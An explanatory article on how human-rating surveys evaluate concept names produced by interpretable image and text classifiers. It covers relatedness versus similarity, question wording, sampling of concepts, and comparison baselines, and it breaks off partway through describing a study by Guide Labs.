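# Surveys that rate how well model-derived concept names relate to class names

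## Concept names, class names and the judgment a survey asks for

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. The word for that category, such as "cliff", is the class name. Most classifiers give no reason that a person could follow, but some explain a prediction through concepts. A concept is a feature that the model uses, or that its designers make it use, and that should match something a person can recognise. The word or phrase attached to it is its concept name. For "cliff", the concept names might include "rocks", "canyon" and "beach".

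Software now chooses many concept names, and it can choose badly, so researchers run surveys to check them. In these surveys, raters judge how well one or more concept names fit a class, or which of two lists fits it better. A good score can mean different things, depending on how the names were chosen and what the raters saw.

### Concept bottleneck models

Most of the classifiers in question are concept bottleneck models, a term introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A function g scores the image x on each of k concepts, and a function f predicts the class from those scores alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In one of the paper's two tests, the model scored a knee x-ray on ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and predicted a grade of arthritis. In the other, it scored a photograph of a bird on 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and predicted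 one of 200 species. Because the image can affect the prediction only through the concept scores, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one score and see how the grade changes.

Koh and colleagues took their concepts from people. Their training images were labelled with concepts as well as classes, so they could directly measure concept accuracy, which is how often the predicted concepts match the labelled ones. On the bird photographs, the models got about 97 per cent of the concepts right. But concept labels are expensive, and many tasks have none. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of the field, counts this among the main limitations of the design and lists what researchers use instead: a knowledge base, a list of common English words, or a language model.

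In most of these newer models the second step is a weighted sum. For the class "cliff" it looks like this:

score(cliff) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here cⱼ is the strength of concept j in the image, wⱼ is the weight between concept j and "cliff", and the product wⱼcⱼ is that concept's contribution. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, averaged the contributions over all the validation images of a class in Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and listed the concepts with the highest averages. The list for "cliff" included rocks, canyon, beach, gibraltar and montserrat. It also included "cliffs", which explains very little because it is just the plural of the class name.

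### Where the names come from

Some methods start from the class name. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, ask the language model GPT-3 to describe what members of a class look like, collect 500 sentences for each class, split them into short phrases and delete the words of the class name. A selection step then favours phrases that fit the images of only a few classes and that together cover varied features. Finally CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, scores how well each phrase matches each image. For "cliff" this procedure might produce "steep rock face" or "drops straight to the sea". The phrases exist because a language model connected them with the class, so when survey respondents rate them as related to the class name, they are recognising roughly the connection that the method built in.

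Rao and colleagues work in the opposite order: they first find features and only then look for words. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's vector for an image as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock (8,192 in the version they put to raters). Each direction p lies in the same space as CLIP's vectors for words. The name of the feature is the word from a vocabulary V, here the 20,000 most frequent English words, whose vector T(v) points most nearly the same way:

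name(p) = the v in V with the highest cos(p, T(v))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The calculation does not use the class name, and Rao and colleagues did not filter class names out of the vocabulary, so "cliffs" could appear under "cliff".

The names depend heavily on the vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from it, features that responded to bridges took names such as "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. The names "gibraltar" and "montserrat" may have a similar cause. Rao and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned to associate these places with cliffs from its training data, and a vocabulary of single words has no entry for "sheer rock face". Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, criticise such names as imprecise. They keep the matching rule but enlarge the vocabulary, and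 they also consider relations between concepts when choosing names. If one feature is almost always active on the image patches where a second is active, they treat the first as the parent of the second, as "ship boat" is of "sailboat".

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) also draws on 20,000 common words, but removes the class name, the words that compose it, its synonyms and its broader categories. More unusually, the weight between a concept and a class, such as "rocks" and "cliff", is the cosine similarity between the text vectors of the two names, rather than a value learned from images. The weights therefore already measure how related the names are, and raters who approve of the strongest concepts are largely confirming that the text encoder's similarity scores match their own sense of the words.

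A more recent approach uses a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, to name the features. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the non-activating images are random, and half closely resemble the activating ones, to force a more specific description. The instructions forbid class names, and the software tries again if one appears. They regard the resulting name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does, so they do not use the original features as the bottleneck. Instead, they have the multimodal model mark whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images per concept, and train a new layer on those marks.

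### Three links behind one label

People who call a concept name interpretable can have different relations in mind. One is between the concept name and the class name, such as whether "rocks" has anything to do with "cliff". Anyone who knows English can judge this without seeing a picture. Another is between the name and the images, such as whether the photographs that most activate the feature show rocks. A rater needs the photographs to judge this, but the class hardly matters. A third is between the name and what the model computes, such as whether the feature responds to rocks wherever they occur, and not to something else that tends to appear beside them. A rater can't determine this from the words, and can only partly determine it from a dozen photographs.

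A relatedness survey measures the link between concept names and class names. In *ConEx* (2026), for example, raters judged software-made sets of concepts for ten ImageNet classes on a 10-point scale, and the sets scored 8.5 for correspondence to the target class. That score is good evidence that the words suit the classes, but no evidence that the model detects what the words describe. The user study by Rao and colleagues instead showed raters images that activate the concept, so it provides evidence about the link between names and images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a similar study for text models, in which raters judged candidate names against only the words that a concept makes unusually frequent and saw no class names.

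A concept name can seem related to a class name even when the image doesn't contain the concept. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, the model mistakes an indoor bus station for an airport terminal, and "plane" is among the top concepts although the photograph contains no plane. A rater who saw only "plane" and "airport terminal" would presumably approve. Conversely, "jaw" was a top concept for an image of a drink pitcher, which looks like nonsense from the words alone, but Rao and colleagues point out that the pitcher's opening resembles a jaw.

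Yang and colleagues describe a concept called "usually round" that ranks both circles and stripes highly. The name might suit a class of round objects perfectly and still misdescribe the computation. They used two measures to separate such cases. For factuality, raters saw ten photographs of the class and picked those that the concept described. For groundability, raters did the same with the ten photographs that CLIP ranked highest for the concept. Averaged over eleven datasets, the step that selects distinctive and varied phrases raised factuality slightly, from 22.8 to 24.0 per cent, but cut groundability from 22.5 to 14.1 per cent.

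Even concept names that people supplied and labelled may not describe what the model uses. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied interpretation methods to trained bottleneck models with expert-defined concepts and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Testing the wording of a label such as "wing colour" therefore can't show which features of the input the model uses.

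### Why researchers ask people

There seems to be no generally accepted automatic measure of whether a concept makes sense to a person. Classification accuracy is unsuitable because, as De Santis and colleagues point out, earlier work got similar accuracy with random words in place of the concepts. This can happen because of leakage, where the concept scores carry information about the class beyond what their names express, and the second step of the model learns to use it.

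Labelled data can help where they exist, but Rao and colleagues note that few datasets include concept labels, and that the labels may describe different things in the image from those a model has discovered. They tried one such dataset, SUNAttributes, which has 102 labelled attributes. For the comparison, they had to rename their features using those attributes, merge features that shared a name and discard poor matches. The overlap between predicted and labelled concepts was 18.3 on the Jaccard index (the concepts on both lists as a share of those on either), against 22.0 for a baseline that queried CLIP for the attributes directly. Neither figure measures whether a person would find the original names sensible. Automatic similarity scores between concept names and class names are another substitute, but they would be circular for a model like Sammani and colleagues', because similar scores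 already set its weights.

### Related or similar

Asking people how well two words go together is difficult because the question can be about either relatedness or similarity. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013) defines semantic relatedness as the strength of the connection in meaning between two things, whatever the type of connection. Part, place, use and association all count. Semantic similarity counts only taxonomic links, which connect things of a similar kind. Tea and cup are highly related but not similar, because tea is a drink and a cup is a vessel. Substitution is a rough test of similarity, because coffee can stand in for tea but a cup cannot. *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) gives door and knob, tree and shade, and gym and weights as other pairs that are related but not similar.

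The "cliff" list mixes similar concepts with related ones. "Canyon" is fairly similar to "cliff", since both are landforms with steep sides. "Rocks" are what a cliff consists of, and a "beach" often lies at the foot of one. "Gibraltar" is a place known for a great rock. "Montserrat" could be a mountain in Catalonia or an island in the Caribbean, and a rater can't tell which from the word alone. If raters are asked about similarity, they will mark "rocks" down for being a material, which would be perverse, because an explanation of a class ought to mention what its members are made of and what surrounds them. Relatedness is the better question for this purpose, although "cliffs" would probably get the highest score on the list while telling the reader least about why the model chose "cliff".

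Raters do not distinguish similarity from association unprompted, and the wording of the question determines which one they judge. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, examined WordSim-353, a widely used set of rated word pairs. Its instructions asked for a "similarity score" from 0 to 10, but described 0 as "totally unrelated" and 10 as "VERY closely related". Coffee and cup received 6.8, more than car and train. For their own set, Hill and colleagues told 500 raters to judge similarity as opposed to association, and pairs such as movie and theater, which had scored 7.7 in an older set, scored low. In *SuperSim* (2021), a Swedish set, raters judge every pair twice, once for each relation. The instructions explain that "car and tyre are related even if they are not synonyms".

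Similarity and association overlap enough that it is easy to miss when a survey confuses them. Hill and colleagues took word pairs from a free-association database, in which people had written down the first related word that came to mind, and compared the strength of association with a similarity measure based on distance in WordNet, a dictionary arranged by kinds. The correlation was 0.65, but over a tenth of the pairs, including refrigerator and food, scored below 0.25 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Many concept names are related to their class names much as food is related to refrigerator, so a loosely worded survey can produce misleading ratings for the pairs it is meant to measure.

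In measurement theory, a survey can fail in reliability, which is how far a repeat of the survey would give the same scores, or in validity, which is how far the scores measure what the researchers say they measure. WordSim-353 was weak in both. The ratings of any two raters correlated at only 0.611 on average, and the scores that people cited as similarity mostly measured association. More raters would have made the average scores more stable, but those scores would still have measured association.

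## What raters are asked

The people who rated WordSim-353 saw two words and a scale. People who rate concepts often see photographs, highlighted passages of text, or a model's whole explanation of a prediction. What they see largely determines which link they judge. A rater who gets ten photographs of cliffs and the phrase "steep rock face" will compare the phrase with the photographs, whatever the researchers call the score.

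### Picking the photographs that fit a phrase

Yang and colleagues did without a rating scale. Their raters saw a phrase, such as "feta cheese and kalamata olives", and a grid of photographs, and ticked every photograph with a part or aspect that the phrase described. They did not see the class name. The researchers turned the ticks into factuality and groundability:

factuality(c) = photographs ticked ÷ k photographs of the class

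groundability(c) = photographs ticked ÷ the k photographs that CLIP ranks highest for concept c

Here k is 10, except for factuality on one flower dataset, which had only enough photographs for a k of 8. If a rater ticks six of ten cliff photographs for "steep rock face", the factuality of that phrase is 60 per cent. Each grid also held two control photographs from other classes, and the researchers generally threw out answers in which the rater ticked a control.

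Factuality comes close to testing the link between concept name and class name, but it uses photographs in place of the class name, which makes it stricter than a question about words. One of the model's top three concepts for the arctic tern was that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. Someone who read only the words would probably call that closely related to "arctic tern", but no photograph of a tern shows it. Groundability tests the link between the concept name and the images. It also gives some evidence about the classifier's computation, because CLIP ranks the photographs by the same scores that the classifier uses.

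A phrase can get no ticks because it doesn't describe the class, because nobody could see it in a photograph, or because the rater doesn't understand it. Yang and colleagues therefore let raters mark a phrase as non-visual, nonsensical or containing unknown words, and counted the mark if at least two of the three raters agreed.

They sampled 20 classes from each of eleven datasets and took the five concepts with the largest weights for each class, which made 100 concepts per dataset. They collected three annotations for each concept from a total of 477 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The averages over the eleven datasets were as follows.

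| Version of the model | Factuality | Groundability | Non-visual | Nonsensical | Unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.0% | 14.1% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Concepts picked at random from the candidates | 22.8% | 22.5% | 5.6% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Random starting weights | 14.1% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% |

These scores are low. With the full method, raters ticked on average fewer than 2.5 of ten photographs of the class, and fewer than 1.5 of the ten that CLIP had ranked highest for the phrase. The full method also had the lowest groundability of the three versions. Yang and colleagues suggest that CLIP has more difficulty matching images to the specific, varied phrases from the method's selection step. They add that the very small pictures in two of the datasets made the task difficult for raters.

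The averages combine results that varied between datasets. Yang and colleagues report that the full method did better than random selection on both measures for ImageNet, the best known of the eleven datasets. On nine of the other ten, its groundability was lower than with random selection, including a dataset of human actions where it was 8.1 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for random selection. A survey of ImageNet alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the selection step.

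The last row of the table shows the results of training with random starting weights. Normally, training starts with higher weights between a class and the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for it. The change lowered factuality by ten points and raised groundability by six. An average of the two scores, presented as "interpretability", would have hidden most of the effect.

For ImageNet, the researchers also built models from WordNet definitions and Wikipedia sentences, and the phrases from both sources scored significantly lower than the GPT-3 phrases on factuality and groundability. In a plot of CLIP's text vectors, however, the human-written phrases overlapped more with the class names than the GPT-3 phrases did. Many of the human-written phrases apparently came close to restating the class name, which would make them look related to it. A survey that showed only words might therefore have ranked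 the sources in the opposite order.

### Rating a name against whatever activates the concept

For each feature, Rao and colleagues showed raters one word, such as "window", and a grid of twelve images, with the four that activated the feature most from each of three datasets. They did not show a class name. Raters then rated, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"), whether the images shared a concept that a person could understand and whether the word described that concept accurately. The second question also had a "Not Applicable" option for raters who had found no common concept.

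Both questions concern the link between name and images, but asking them separately distinguishes two kinds of failure. If a feature responds to bridges but is named "prague", the images share an obvious theme that the word misses, so the first rating should be high and the second low. If the images have nothing in common, no word would fit. Rao and colleagues found features of both kinds. Both would have scored badly on a single question about how well the word fits, though the first kind needs only a better vocabulary and the second may be useless as a concept.

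The survey covered 24 features, 15 from the sparse autoencoder and nine from CLIP's own image features, which an earlier automatic method, CLIP-Dissect, had named. Rao and colleagues circulated it internally and received 22 responses. Raters found the autoencoder's features more consistent than CLIP's, and consistency fell as the match between a feature's direction and its name's text vector weakened. Raters saw each feature's name while they judged the images, which is a flaw because a name can suggest a theme they would not have noticed unaided. It would have been safer to reveal the name after the first answer.

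Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, used a similar set-up for text classifiers, which do things like sort film reviews into positive and negative. For each concept, raters saw the three passages that activated it most, with the responsible words highlighted, and a summary of at most ten words that GPT-4o had written. The summary plays the part of the concept name. The researchers recruited 42 people through Prolific, an online panel, and had three of them answer each question. There were four questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

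- Consistency: whether the highlighted parts together have a consistent meaning.
- Clarity: whether that meaning is "clear and easy to identify".
- Task relevance: whether the concept has anything to do with what the classifier is for.
- Comprehensibility: whether the concept is "comprehensible and easy for humans to understand".

Consistency is much the same as Rao and colleagues' first question and depends mainly on the passages. Task relevance is the closest of the four to a relatedness question, but it relates a concept to the task rather than to a class. Praise for the acting and complaints about the plot are both relevant to judging film reviews, but they point to opposite classes. A high task relevance score therefore doesn't show that a concept suits the class it counts towards.

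Clarity and comprehensibility are hard to tell apart, and it isn't obvious how a concept could score 5 on one and 2 on the other. Sun and colleagues' method had the highest average on all four criteria in all seven tasks. The averages alone don't show whether the method was really better in all four respects or whether raters formed one overall impression and entered it four times.

Sun and colleagues ran a separate study of whether the summaries describe the passages, which none of the four questions covers directly. Raters scored their agreement with each summary, again from 1 to 5, and the averages ran from 4.14 to 4.63 across the seven datasets. The study covered all of the method's concepts, and GPT-4o was told to write "No relation found" when the highlighted parts had no common meaning. A rater who agrees with that summary is confirming that the concept is meaningless, so the averages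 are better evidence that GPT-4o's summaries match human opinion than that the concepts make sense.

### Getting raters to supply the name

A survey can also show raters the images and ask what they have in common. *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* describes a survey of this kind for BotCL, an image classifier that learns its concepts without labels and leaves them unnamed. Raters saw the images that activated a concept most, with the relevant regions highlighted. The BotCL researchers considered asking for free descriptions but provided a fixed vocabulary instead, because free descriptions would be difficult to compare.

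For handwritten digits, raters combined one of three positions with one of eight shapes, as in "upper" and "a horizontal line". For birds, they chose from lists of body parts, colours, textures, actions and backgrounds. In both cases they could answer "None of them". Each digit concept went to 20 raters and each bird concept to 30. Two of the resulting scores are simple, apart from some weighting in the second:

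discovery rate = answers other than "None of them" ÷ all answers

consistency = pairs of raters who chose the same term ÷ all pairs of raters

The third was the mutual information between the answers for two different concepts, which is high when raters describe both in the same way.

The researchers repeated the survey with two sets of made-up concepts as reference points for these numbers. For the first set, they picked terms from the vocabulary, found ten images for each and marked the right regions by hand. The second set used random images with random highlights.

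| Images and concepts | Discovery rate | Consistency | Mutual information (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, hand-marked | 100% | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| Digits, BotCL | 82.5% | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| Digits, random | 12.2% | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| Birds, hand-marked | 94.9% | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| Birds, BotCL | 87.4% | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| Birds, random | 21.2% | 0.198 | 0.574 |

Raters readily found patterns that weren't there, naming a concept in about a fifth of their answers on random bird images. Compared with that, 87.4 per cent is a good result. The evidence that the bird concepts differ from one another is much weaker. On mutual information, BotCL's concepts score about as close to the random ones as to the hand-marked ones, and even the hand-marked ones score poorly. Raters' answers clustered on a few terms, such as "wing", "black" and "perching", which apply to many bird photographs. Such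 terms also make it easier for raters to agree.

The fixed vocabulary also forces a rater who sees a clear pattern that the list doesn't cover to choose "None of them" or the nearest wrong term. The hand-marked concepts didn't have this problem because the researchers had built them from the list.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, asked 72 participants 18 questions each, using three types of task. Participants named a set of images that illustrated one concept, picked the image that best represented a concept, or found an intruder, an image that didn't belong. The researchers treated naming as a test of human understanding and the other two tasks as tests of plausibility. They concluded that people found their model's concepts easier to interpret than those of the comparison models.

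Sun and colleagues also used an intruder task, in which raters saw four highlighted passages, one of which belonged to a different concept. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. For Sun and colleagues' own method, raters were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. An intruder task has a correct answer, so raters can't raise the score by being generous. But they can find the intruder without any name, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the concept's name fits.

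Naming tasks have the same limitation when the concept has no name, as in BotCL. They test the images by showing that people could name the concept. To check a name that software has chosen, researchers could ask raters for their own names first and then compare. If most raters write "rocks" for a feature that the software called "rocks", that is better evidence than a high rating, because nobody prompted them with the word. Someone would still have to decide whether "boulders" or "crag" counts as a match, the difficulty that led the BotCL researchers to use a fixed list.

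### Two questions with one answer

A survey page at the Middle East Technical University in Ankara shows raters an image and two explanations of how concept bottleneck models classified it, each with concepts and their weights. The instructions list four criteria: the concepts should be visible in the image and meaningful for the class, the weights should reflect which concepts ought to matter most, the concepts should form a clear rationale without repetition, and the explanation should justify the prediction. The rater then chooses the one explanation that is "more informative and faithful". Asking about two qualities in a single choice is an easy wording mistake to make.

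Survey designers call this a double-barrelled question because it covers two things and allows one answer. Suppose the photograph shows a cliff. Explanation A lists "rocks", "sea" and "gibraltar", and explanation B lists only "rocks". One rater picks A because it is more informative, while another picks B because Gibraltar isn't in the picture. If half the raters choose each, the researchers can't tell whether people saw no difference or saw two clear differences that cancelled out. A large majority for A would be nearly as hard to interpret, since the researchers wouldn't know which criterion had decided it. The page invites comments, which might help, but they are optional.

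The word "faithful" causes a separate problem, because an explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed, and raters can't check that independently. The criterion about weights can even lower a faithful explanation's rating. If a model recognises cliffs mainly by the sea beneath them, a faithful explanation would give "sea" the largest weight, and a rater who thinks rocks should matter more would mark it down. An explanation can therefore score well because its reasons look sensible, even when they aren't the model's real reasons.

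Raters also have limited time. METU estimates about ten minutes for 20 pairs, or half a minute per pair. Applying four criteria to two explanations takes eight judgments, and few people will make all eight in that time. Most will presumably use whichever criterion they think of first. Asking about one criterion at a time would take longer or cover fewer images, but it would be clear which criterion each answer reflects.

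Sun and colleagues' phrase "clear and easy to identify" also combines two criteria, but this is less of a problem because the two will usually agree.

### Three questions about "cliff"

Yang and colleagues, Rao and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and METU all showed their raters images or passages, so their scores can't isolate the link between a concept name and a class name. To measure that link, raters should see only the two names, as in the word-pair ratings that linguists collect.

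A researcher might first write a vague question such as "How well does 'rocks' explain 'cliff'?" A rater could take it to be about the words, some photographs or the model, so the researcher can split it into three questions.

| What the rater sees | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The words "rocks" and "cliff", with no images | How closely is "rocks" connected with "cliff"? Count any connection, including what a cliff is made of and what is found near one. | 1 (not at all) to 5 (very closely) |
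| The twelve images that most activate the concept, with no class name | In which of these images can you see rocks? | Tick any number, or "none" |
| Two photographs, and the concept name "rocks" | The model gave one of these photographs a much higher score for "rocks". Which one? | Left or right |

The first question is about relatedness, and the instruction to count any connection keeps raters from judging similarity instead. An ambiguous name such as "montserrat" also needs a short definition, or the average will mix ratings of two different places.

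The second has the form Yang and colleagues used for groundability. "Can you see rocks?" is better than "Do these images fit 'rocks'?", because a rater might think a sandy beach fits "rocks" well enough. Raters aren't shown the class name, so that they don't tick an image just because they expect rocks on a cliff.

The researchers already know the answer to the third question, so they can check the rater's choice against the model. How much this reveals depends on the photographs. If one shows a rocky cliff and the other a kitchen, raters will be right whether the feature responds to rocks or to cliffs. A more useful pair would be a cliff covered in grass and a garden with a heap of rocks. Raters who trust the name will choose the garden, which will have the higher score if the feature responds to rocks but not if it responds to the shape of a cliff. One pair proves little, so the researchers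 would need many that separate rocks from the things that usually appear beside them.

The name "gibraltar" shows why the three answers should be kept separate. It would probably do fairly well on the first question, at least among people who know about the rock. It might fail completely on the second if the images show cliffs from all over the world. Raters might still do well on the third by guessing that a feature called "gibraltar" responds more strongly to a bare cliff than to a garden.

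## Choosing the classes, concepts and comparison labels

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading score if researchers ask it about an unrepresentative set of words. A high rating for "rocks" and "cliff" is no evidence about the model's other classes. An average of 4 out of 5 is also hard to interpret without knowing what a bad name would score on the same scale.

### Drawing the sample

Researchers who pick classes by hand may choose familiar ones that have little in common. Sammani and colleagues ran one test of their model, which was not a survey, on ten ImageNet classes taken from earlier work, including tench (a fish), church, chainsaw and golf ball. A survey using these classes would be easy to answer, because almost any sensible concept name for one class would be plainly wrong for most of the others. Some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are much more alike, such as "tiger shark"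 and "hammerhead shark". Results for hand-picked classes apply only to those classes, whereas a random sample supports an estimate for all 1,000.

Researchers can also choose concepts either by how much they contribute to a class or at random. The concepts that contribute most to a class are the ones a user of the model would read, so they suit a survey about explanations. But they are only a small part of what the model has learned, and the rest may be worse. A random draw from all the concepts covers the rest, but it works better for questions about names and images than for questions about class names. Most concepts have little to do with any one class, so pairing "cliff" with a random concept would usually produce an unrelated pair, and the low rating wouldn't count against the model. For a relatedness survey, it is better to draw the classes at random and take the top few concepts for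 each.

A fixed rule can also prevent cherry-picking. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) took all its concepts from the first eight neurons and used a random number generator to choose among the images that activated each concept most. Participants agreed with the given labels 97 per cent of the time. The rule is sound if the neurons are numbered arbitrarily, although eight is a small number to generalise from. It would fail for Wittenmayer and colleagues' model, because their training method makes the low-numbered features capture coarse, general information and later ones capture the detail.

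With a small random sample, there is a risk of missing a whole kind of concept by bad luck. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the concepts into groups and drawing some from each. Rao and colleagues sorted their 8,192 features by how closely each one matched its name's text vector, then drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. The middle group holds about half of the features but supplied only a third of the sample, so a plain average over the 15 would not estimate the average for the whole model. That requires weights:

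average = (2,000 × top + 4,192 × middle + 2,000 × bottom) ÷ 8,192

Here "top", "middle" and "bottom" stand for the average ratings in each group. Rao and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting consistency separately for each group.

Wittenmayer and colleagues ran a much larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They sorted concepts into five groups of equal size by how often each concept activates, then sampled equally from each group. The study had three tasks, and five annotators were intended for every question. None of the tasks showed annotators a class name or the software's name for a concept.

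- In the consistency task, raters saw the five images that most activated a concept, with the responsible "focus regions" marked, and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent they were. The task covered 908 concepts, plus 92 fake ones made of random images and regions.
- In the naming task, which had the same numbers of real and fake concepts, raters wrote a label of one or two words or answered "NA".
- In the relationship task, raters saw three images for each of two concepts and rated from 1 to 5 how related the concepts were. It covered 990 pairs that the model treats as parent and child, such as a vehicle and a part of it, and 110 random pairs.

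After exclusions, the tasks had 152, 107 and 158 participants respectively. Raters found more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent and judged most of the parent–child pairs mostly or fully related. In the relationship task, raters judged how related two concepts were through images, so these scores can't replace ratings of how well concept names relate to class names.

Consistency and naming scores were similar across the five frequency groups, but slightly better for rarer concepts. Wittenmayer and colleagues expected this, because frequently active concepts tend to be more general and appear in more varied images. Since the groups were of equal size, a plain average estimates the quality of a typical concept in the model. But users see frequent concepts more often, so the typical concept in an explanation is probably slightly worse than that average. To estimate the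 quality of the concepts users see, researchers would have to weight each concept by how often it activates.

### Faulty items

A good sample can still contain items that raters can't judge properly. The most obvious case is "cliffs" as a concept name for the class "cliff", because a model that just repeated its class names would be rated very highly.

One remedy is to filter out the class name, its synonyms and its broader categories, as Sammani and colleagues do. For "tiger shark", their filter removes "tiger", "shark", "fish" and "animal", as well as other species of the same kind. They asked GPT-4o-mini to list the related terms as single words, and gave it "fish, animal, cyprinid, carp, vertebrate" as the example answer for "tench".

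The filter can miss some terms. A rule that looks for exact matches with "cliff" won't catch "cliffs" unless the language model lists the plural. A similar rule for "hammerhead shark" wouldn't catch "hammer", since it is only part of a word. Sammani and colleagues mention that "duck" was among the top concepts for "drake", though the rules should arguably have excluded it because a drake is a male duck.

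The filter can also remove too much. It might drop "canyon" from the "cliff" list because the two are similar landforms, although "canyon" tells the reader something about what the model responds to. The problem is more serious for a classifier that Rao and colleagues trained to separate land birds from water birds. The five concepts they kept for "landbird" included "sparrow", "parrot", "crow" and "forest". The filter would probably delete the three birds and keep "forest", so raters would judge a model that seemed to recognise birds by their background. Yet when they removed the bird concepts from both classes, Rao and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 82.8 to 60.8 per cent. If the filter wasn't part of the model's design, it is safer to leave such names in the survey, mark them as leaks of the class name, and report the average with and without them.

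Ambiguous words cause a different problem. Sammani and colleagues found that their model linked "drake" to "rihanna", "robbie" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician than with the bird. It also linked "african grey", a parrot, to "ethiopian", "tanzania", "purple" and "blue". They add that such errors account for only about 0.01 per cent of the prediction score. This is limited reassurance, because an equal share for each of the 20,000 concepts would be 0.005 per cent.

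If a survey showed only words, some raters would make the same mistake as the text encoder. Someone who thought of the musician rather than the duck would rate "rihanna" as closely related to "drake", and the model's error would count as a success. Showing raters a short definition of the class prevents this. Defining an ambiguous concept name is harder, because someone must first check the activating images to see which sense fits. Definitions also give raters help that the model's users won't have if they see only the word.

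Differences between two sets of names can make a comparison unfair. Rao and colleagues' names are single words, while Yang and colleagues' are phrases, so a comparison between them would partly be a comparison of styles. A list of ten names is also more likely than a list of five to include an apt name, and more likely to include a silly one. Researchers can take the same number of concepts from each model, choose them by the same rule and print them in the same format. They can't make the styles equal without changing the names, because cutting "drops straight to the sea" down to "sea" would produce a different concept name.

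Finally, the rater may not know the class. Few people outside angling know much about the tench, and a guess of 3 from someone who has never heard of it looks the same as a considered 3. An "I don't know this word" option separates the two. In their intruder task, De Santis and colleagues counted "None" as incorrect, which is reasonable when the answer is visible in the images. In a relatedness survey, not knowing the class is no evidence against the concept name, so the answer should count as missing. Researchers should still report how many raters chose it, so that readers can tell if the average describes only the familiar classes.

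### What to compare a score with

Random words give a baseline, the score of a name that has no connection with the thing it should describe. In their naming task, Wittenmayer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the names that raters wrote and the names that the software had assigned, then repeated the calculation with names drawn at random from the model's own set. The assigned names were much closer to the raters' names (p < 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶). With up to 5,000 answers, however, even a modest advantage would be statistically significant. An inexact name, such as "harbour" for a sailboat feature, would also score higher than a random one.

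A floor is especially useful for comparing models with different vocabularies. If a model's few concepts are all everyday objects, its names will often match a photograph by chance. Wittenmayer and colleagues had the language model GPT-5-mini judge whether the top ten concepts named for a photograph were present in it, and compared each method with random names from its own set. Names from their own method beat the random ones by 42.8 percentage points, and names from Rao and colleagues' method did so by 20.4 points. These results don't show that people would agree with GPT-5-mini's judgments.

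The fake concepts in the consistency task were less suitable as a floor. Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded any rater who scored a fake concept above 3, so the remaining scores were bound to be low. This rule was harsh, because raters in the BotCL survey readily found patterns in random images. Researchers who want a floor should use separate items to catch careless raters.

Names written by people provide a reference point higher up the scale. If these names average only 3.5, a score of 3.5 for the software's names is respectable. But human names don't set an upper limit on the score, since the people who write them may be hurried or know little about the subject.

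The hardest comparison is with a close distractor, a name that would suit a similar concept but not this one. Raters can reject a random word without thinking about the concept, but to reject a close distractor they have to notice what is specific to the concept. Images can also be close distractors. In the intruder questions in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, the intruder activated a different concept from the other four images, but the researchers had found both concepts from the same neuron or starting point.

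### A study with all of these comparisons

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a study that used human names, close distractors and a few filler labels as a floor. A team at Guide Labs trained a text model with a library of 33,732 concepts. Most of the library was built by software that sorted millions of descriptive tags into clusters and a language model that named each cluster. The team wanted to know whether these names described something people would recognise or only sounded plausible.

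Instead of the original texts, raters saw each concept's "lifted words", those with the highest lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) ÷ P(w)

P(w | c) is the frequency of word w in passages with concept c, and P(w) is its frequency in all passages. A word that is five times as common in passages with the concept as in all passages has a lift of 5. The team left out very rare words, which can get a high lift by chance.

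The sample contained 100 concepts, stratified by subject. Ten came from each of the nine largest branches of a library classification, and ten from the remaining branches together. Science makes up 38 per cent of the library but at most a tenth of the sample, so the averages give small subjects more weight than they have in the model.

In phase 1, nine annotators gave 303 responses, with a median of three annotators per concept. They saw the lifted words, wrote a name for them and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52, with 55 per cent of ratings at 4 or 5, 27 per cent at 3, and 17 per cent at 1 or 2. Some word lists therefore had no clear meaning for a name to capture.

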